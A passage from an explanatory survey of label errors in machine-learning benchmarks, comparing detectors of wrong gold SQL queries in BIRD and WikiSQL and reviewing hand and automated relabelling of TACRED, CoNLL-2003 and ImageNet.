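SALUS adds 44 rules, each of which labels a gold query "correct" or "incorrect", or abstains. Some compare results, some look for structural differences such as a missing join, and some compare the gold query with the wording of the question. Nobody has checked the labels in advance, so a statistical model estimates each rule's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. SALUS then learns when to trust each language model from the 250 gold queries that seem most likely to be right and the 250 that seem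 most likely to be wrong. This raised precision on the 200 questions to 80.5% and recall to 91.2%. In a stricter test that kept SALUS from learning from its own guesses about the test questions, precision was 76.9% and recall was 88.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested SQLDriller, which writes ten alternative queries and builds small databases where the queries return different results. A language model answers the question directly from each small database, and SQLDriller flags the gold query if an alternative matches those answers more often than the gold query does. This should help with errors that don't show up on the real data, such as a missing DISTINCT when the table happens to have no duplicates. But among 71 errors involving DISTINCT or LIMIT (which restricts the number of rows returned), SQLDriller found 41 and SALUS found 65.

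### Why the recall figures differ

| Detector | Examples | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Known errors used to measure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR-Agent | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 | 83 | 85.7 | 161 that the Arcwise team had found |
| SAR-Agent | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 | 89 | not measured | none |
| The same kind of reviewer | BIRD training set, about 2,500 | 90.6 | 24.5 | all that experts found in several rounds |
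| SAR-Agent | BIRD development set, 298 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 166 that reviewers confirmed by hand |
| SQLDriller | the same 298 | 68.0 | 61.5 | the same 166 |
| SALUS | the same 298 | 91.1 | 92.8 | the same 166 |
| SALUS | the 200 random questions among them | 80.5 | 91.2 | 68 that reviewers confirmed by hand |

The precision figures are fairly consistent, though SALUS's is lower on the random questions because they contain fewer errors. It raised 15 false alarms in each set, against 154 correct flags in the larger set and 62 in the smaller, random one.

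Recall depends much more on the list of known errors. SAR-Agent's 85.7% recall on Mini-Dev means it found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise's experts had noticed. Errors that one team notices are probably easier than average for software to find too. The longer list of 263 faulty questions from the finished audit is no better for measuring recall, because all but 35 came from SAR-Agent's own flags. An unusual error that both SAR-Agent and Arcwise missed would probably not be on the list.

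*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes a more demanding check of the BIRD training data. An expert examined each example against a 15-point checklist before reading the software's report. A second expert then repeated the examination and looked for anything the first had missed. Of the first-round corrections, 16.2% failed verification. The checklist was strict, for example about ties. Such a search finds more errors, including ones the software missed, so the software's measured recall falls.

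This probably does not explain the whole drop to 24.5%. A longer list of known errors lowers recall but cannot change how many examples the software flags. If the published rates all refer to examples, the software flagged only about 16% of the training examples, compared with 55% of Mini-Dev. The cause of this difference is unclear.

The set of 298 questions allows a fairer comparison because two doctoral students judged every question, whether or not any software had flagged it. However, 98 of its 166 errors came from corrections by the BIRD team, and Zhou and colleagues kept only corrections that changed the query's result. Methods that compare results catch such errors more easily. The students may also have missed errors, since the group behind SQLDriller judged about half of the development set wrong. If half of the 200 random questions were wrong, SALUS's recall could be at most 77%,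 because it flagged only 77 questions in total.

### Errors the detector shares

Confident learning fails on systematic errors for the same reason as methods that train on low-loss examples. The model learns the error, so the correct labels look suspicious. In the earlier example of 120 similar questions, confident learning's ranking gives the 80 with the wrong operator a value of about +0.33 and the 40 correct ones about −0.33.

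Language models that have not trained on a benchmark's labels are less exposed to this problem, but they can still make the annotators' mistakes. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four will be wrong and agree at most 1.5% of the time. The mistakes are not independent when the data lead every model to the same wrong answer. For example, one question asks how many posts were created on a certain day, but two tables that should list the same posts have different numbers of rows. If all the models choose the same table as the annotator, no disagreement reveals the error. SALUS found only four of seven errors of this kind, and SAR-Agent, which can examine the tables, found five, but seven cases are too few to show that SAR-Agent is better.

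Faulty background knowledge could cause the same problem, because a model that follows it will repeat the annotator's error. SALUS caught all three such errors in the set, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models ignoring the faulty knowledge.

Hand-written rules can also make the same mistake as the labels. One of SALUS's rules checks whether a question with "how many" has a gold query with COUNT. WikiSQL's gold query for the question about how many millions of viewers watched "Buzzkill" wrongly uses COUNT, so that rule would support it, although the other rules might outvote it.

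Fine-tuning a detector on the benchmark it is meant to check would make it miss more errors. The model that rarely used DISTINCT properly after training on uncorrected BIRD data would often fail to flag gold queries that wrongly omit it. Gong and colleagues note that models asked to check their own SQL miss many errors because they favour their own output.

Audits that check only the examples where a model disagrees with the label, such as the audit of SQLova's mismatches on WikiSQL, miss wrong labels that the model agrees with. To find those errors, people also need to check some of the examples that the software did not flag.

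A random sample checked by hand can also correct the software's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the true rate is e. SALUS flagged 91.2% of the wrong labels and 11.4% of the correct ones in the random sample, so the share that it flags in the whole development set should be

0.912 · e + 0.114 · (1 − e)

The software flagged 42.8% of the 1,534 questions, which gives a corrected error rate of about 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 45%. The 200 hand-checked questions alone give 34%, with an interval from about 27% to 41%. Running the software on every question hardly narrowed the estimate, though it produced a list of questions to check. The correction also assumes the reviewers' verdicts are right, so it cannot account for errors they missed.

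## What does relabelling repair, and what does it leave?

Relabelling works best on faults that have one right answer and can be recognised by a rule or an expert. Software has repaired number formats and letter case across WikiSQL, but not its wrong aggregation operators. Experts have corrected a wider range of faults in about 2,500 BIRD examples, but nobody has published what their time cost. Models trained on corrected labels usually do better on corrected tests, although some of the published gains come from the corrected tests themselves or from changes to the task.

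### Cleaning WikiSQL with software

Pihulski and colleagues built LLMSQL by repairing the faults they found in WikiSQL's files:

- About 140 tables had a column with no name, which SQL does not allow. They named these columns by hand after looking at the values.
- Some columns stored numbers as text, with commas or plus signs, and some text columns held numbers. Software converted most of these values and reformatted the numbers in the questions to match.
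- Merging identical tables and dropping tables with no questions cut their number from 26,531 to 25,609. Removing repeated questions left 80,330 of the original 80,654.
- WikiSQL records columns and operators as code numbers. LLMSQL replaces these with complete SQL queries.

The largest repair corrected mismatched capital letters. When Pihulski and colleagues ran the gold queries, 49.25% returned nothing. 41.22% of all queries returned nothing only because the query and the table capitalised a name differently. Software first copied the question's capitals into the query. If the query still returned nothing, the software tried other capitalisations and then looked up the spelling in the table. When a new spelling worked, the software changed the question to match.

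These queries mostly had the right meaning. Zhong and colleagues had kept only queries that returned a result, so their software presumably ignored capitalisation. The repair lets the queries work under a case-sensitive comparison, but it also makes the task a little easier than real use, because many questions now spell names exactly as the table does.

### Empty results and wrong operators

After the clean-up, 8.03% of the queries (6,453) still returned nothing, and Pihulski and colleagues leave the cause to future work. The 10.00% mentioned earlier (8,030 queries) also includes the 1,577 COUNT queries whose result is 0. Neither percentage is a rate of wrong operators.

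Only 290 of the 8,030 queries have no operator, which suggests a cause. In SQL, a plain query that matches no rows returns no rows, but a MAX over no rows returns one row with an empty value, and a COUNT returns 0. Zhong and colleagues' filter may have accepted such rows as results. If so, these labels can match their questions and still make poor test items, because a query with the wrong condition often returns the same empty value.

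Pihulski and colleagues left the wrong operators in place because software cannot easily detect them. Their example is the question "How many people attended when the opponent was twins?" The attendance was 23,849, but the gold query counts rows instead of looking it up, and returns 0 because the table spells the team "Twins". The clean-up did not treat a COUNT of 0 as an empty result, which may be why it left the capitalisation uncorrected too.

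### What the LLMSQL scores can show

Pihulski and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on LLMSQL's training questions. The table compares execution accuracy, in per cent, for the six that they also tested with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning:

| Model | Parameters | Five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 22.4 | above 90 |
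| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 53.4 | above 90 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.8 billion | 62.1 | above 90 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 billion | 64.3 | above 90 |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 57.0 | below 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.5 billion | 71.8 | about 78 |

Part of the improvement comes from learning the format. Without fine-tuning, many models wrote needlessly complex queries or used functions that the database did not support. The two columns also cover different questions, since only the fine-tuned models were limited to the test split.

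Pihulski and colleagues report no model trained on the original WikiSQL, so their results do not show that the repairs helped. Training the same model on each version and testing both on questions with hand-checked operators would show the effect of the repairs.

### Correcting BIRD by hand

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReViSQL*, describe how SQL experts corrected the verified BIRD examples used in the reinforcement learning experiments. (The dataset has gone by two names, BIRD-Verified and BIRD-Platinum.) The work had five steps:

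1. An expert looked for conflicts between the question, the background knowledge and the database, and rewrote unclear wording. For example, one question asked for directors of "at least 10 movies", but the background knowledge required more than 10.
2. The expert corrected the query, including its treatment of missing values, ties and duplicates.
3. The expert chose how to grade answers. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, for instance, the grader accepts any two correct titles.
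4. A second expert corrected the example independently and compared the two versions, with a report from reviewing software. If the second expert found a real fault, the example went back to the start.
5. If the two experts still disagreed, a group of three voted.

The experts changed 61.1% of the examples. They changed the query in 52.1% of all the examples, the question in 26.2% and the background knowledge in 18.2%. The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first-round corrections, and some examples took four rounds. Only five cases needed a vote. The experts dropped 1.5% of the examples because the database could not answer the question. For example, one question asked for the number of American suppliers, but the database has no supplier locations.

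The rejection rate suggests that a single expert pass would have left many faults in the data. But agreement after four rounds does not prove that a label is right, because all the experts followed the same rules.

Zhu and colleagues give no cost or time for the experts' work. Jin and Zhu report only the cost of running their reviewing software, which was $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow. At the BIRD rate, running it on that benchmark's roughly 9,500 training examples would cost about $4,200.

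Human time probably costs far more. Two experts examined each of the 2,500 examples at least once. If each examination took ten minutes, they spent more than 800 hours in total. The 15-day manual review of BIRD's development set covered about 100 questions a day, but it may have been less thorough.

Relabelling a small validation set can also help. Developers usually keep the version of a model that scores best on held-out validation questions. When Zhu and colleagues made this choice using corrected validation questions instead of the original BIRD ones, accuracy on the fully corrected test rose by 8.6 points. Their validation set had about 370 questions, 15% of the verified examples.

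### Better models or a better test?

The two effects are easier to separate in TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 sentences. Each sentence has two marked names or phrases and a label for the relation between them, such as "city of birth" or "no relation".

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) corrected only the development and test sets. They ran 49 models and had trained annotators recheck every example that at least half of the models got wrong. The annotators changed 49.9% of the rechecked test labels. On the corrected test set, the models' average F1 score rose from 62.1 to 70.1 without retraining.

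This gain probably overestimates what correcting every label would do, because the annotators mostly rechecked examples that the models had got wrong. They would have missed most of the wrong labels that the models had learned to repeat. Alt and colleagues also rechecked 427 test examples that nearly all the models got right, and changed 8.9% of their labels.

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowd workers relabel the whole TACRED dataset. The original task had offered workers only the relations that suited the recorded types of the two names in a sentence. About 5% of the sentences had a wrong type, such as a law centre tagged as a person, so the right relation might not be on the list. The new task let workers report a wrong type. To exclude careless workers, Stoica and colleagues required a perfect score on a test and used known answers to check one in five of each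 worker's sentences.

The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of the sentences, and the average F1 score of three models rose by 14.3 points. But Stoica and colleagues had also redefined some relations, merged others and removed difficult sentences. To isolate the effect of the labels, they trained and tested on every combination of old and new data, using only relations whose definitions had not changed:

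| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, old test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 72.3 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| C-GCN | 72.6 | 74.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| SpanBERT | 75.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 84.9 |

For these relations, relabelling adds 5.3 to 9.9 points in total. Correcting the test set alone adds 2.2 to 3.9 points, and retraining on the new labels adds another 2.8 to 6.0. SpanBERT, the only one of the three models pretrained on general text, gains the most from both changes.

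Retraining helped largely because models trained on the old labels had learned to overlook relations. Stoica and colleagues found 2,788 test sentences that SpanBERT got right only after training on the new labels. In 84.6% of these, the version trained on the old labels had answered "no relation".

In the third column, models trained on the new labels scored 2.8 to 6.4 points lower on the old test than models trained on the old labels. After retraining, SpanBERT found more of the relations recorded in the old test (79.3%, up from 75.3%), but a smaller share of the relations it reported matched the old labels (66.3%, down from 74.7%). Many of the extra relations were presumably real ones that the original workers had missed. A developer who competes on the old test therefore has a reason to keep the old training labels.

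### Correcting the same articles again

CoNLL-2003, a set of news articles with labelled names, has several corrected versions. Wang and colleagues checked its test set by hand in 2019 and found errors in 186 sentences, or 5.38%. One error labelled "China" as a person. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) concludes from further manual checks that Wang's corrected version fixed essentially all the errors.

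Later work found more errors. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker, 2023) changed 7.0% of the labels in the English dataset, using automatic consistency checks and linking names to the entities they refer to. *CoNLL#* (2024) resolved disagreements between three earlier corrections of the test set, which had used very different approaches, and fixed errors that all three had missed.

On Rücker's version, the best models reach an F1 score of 97.1. The share of their apparent errors that were really correct predictions fell from 47% to 6%, so the remaining errors are much more informative about the models. These figures do not separate the effect of a better model from that of a better test. The *NoiseBench* experiment described earlier isolates the effect of retraining because it used the same corrected test for both models, and retraining alone raised the score by about four points.

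### When one label is not enough

Relabelling ImageNet raises a different problem, because many of its photographs show several objects and the format allows only one label. If a picture shows a dog and a ball, replacing "dog" with "ball" leaves the dog unlabelled. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes a method for the 1.28 million training images in which a strong classifier labels each region of an image separately. The model being trained then gets the labels for whichever part of the image it is shown.

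The paper reports gains on ImageNet and other tasks. However, the classifier had been trained on a large extra collection of images, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from removing wrong labels.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that test sets must record every valid label, even if this remains difficult for training data. It examines whether images with several valid labels help explain why models score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by the same method as the original.

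Text-to-SQL has the same difficulty with ambiguous questions. Zhu and colleagues studied 64 cases in which their best model still failed on the two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. They attributed 44 to ambiguity and 20 to the model. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county. On the version whose questions experts had already corrected, ambiguity accounted for 20 of the 30 cases, and those 20 were about 4% of its 498 questions. Two of the researchers judged their own model's failures, so they may have been generous to it.

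### Correctors have conventions too

Annotators may settle the same ambiguous case by making different rules. For example, one sentence in TACRED describes a man as "a native of Potomac". Alt and colleagues allowed two labels, city of birth and city of residence, while Stoica and colleagues decided that "native" should indicate only birth.

Stoica and colleagues also widened the headquarters relation to cover any branch or office of an organisation. Labels placing organisations in locations became 67.5% more common on average, and 93.9% of the changed ones had previously been labelled "no relation". Some of the 23.9% of labels they call incorrect were therefore acceptable under the old definitions.

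Models learn the conventions of the queries they are trained on. Some verified BIRD queries search for text anywhere within a cell. A model trained on them did the same in 93.8% of its attempts at a test question about black playing cards, but the gold query required an exact match. Both readings of the question are reasonable, since the cell can list several colours.

Conventions can differ even within one research group. Jin and Zhu corrected a question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, but their new query still returns only one driver. The rules that largely the same people wrote for the verified training examples require a query to return everyone who ties.

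Jin and Zhu's method could also favour some systems. They revised each example, up to three times, until they agreed with the reviewing software, which runs on a language model. If they accepted its reading of an unclear question, systems built on similar models would have an advantage.

### Removing suspects instead of correcting them

Deleting a suspect example takes less work than correcting it, because nobody has to write a new label. How well deletion works depends on the detector. Suppose 340 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and the detector flags 90% of them, with 80% of its flags correct. Deleting everything it flags leaves about 618 examples, of which 34 are mislabelled, so the noise rate falls from 34% to 5.5%.

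The reviewing software that Zhu and colleagues used on the BIRD training data would have done much worse, because it found only about a quarter of the errors. Deleting the examples it flagged would have lowered the noise rate from 61% to about 55%.

Deleting mislabelled examples also changes the mix of examples that remain. Corrections to BIRD often made queries more complex, so deleting those examples instead would probably remove many of the harder problems. A similar loss of hard examples probably explains why dropping the mislabelled sentences helped so little in *NoiseBench*. When errors are random and data is plentiful, as in the experiments on Laya, deletion should work nearly as well as correction.

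Deleting examples from a test set is riskier than relabelling them, because it can raise scores by making the test easier. Stoica and colleagues removed 13,739 English sentences, or 13%, mostly because the marked words covered only part of a name, as when only "Champions" was marked in "Champions League". Such sentences may have no right label, but systems that extract relations from real text will have to process similar ones.
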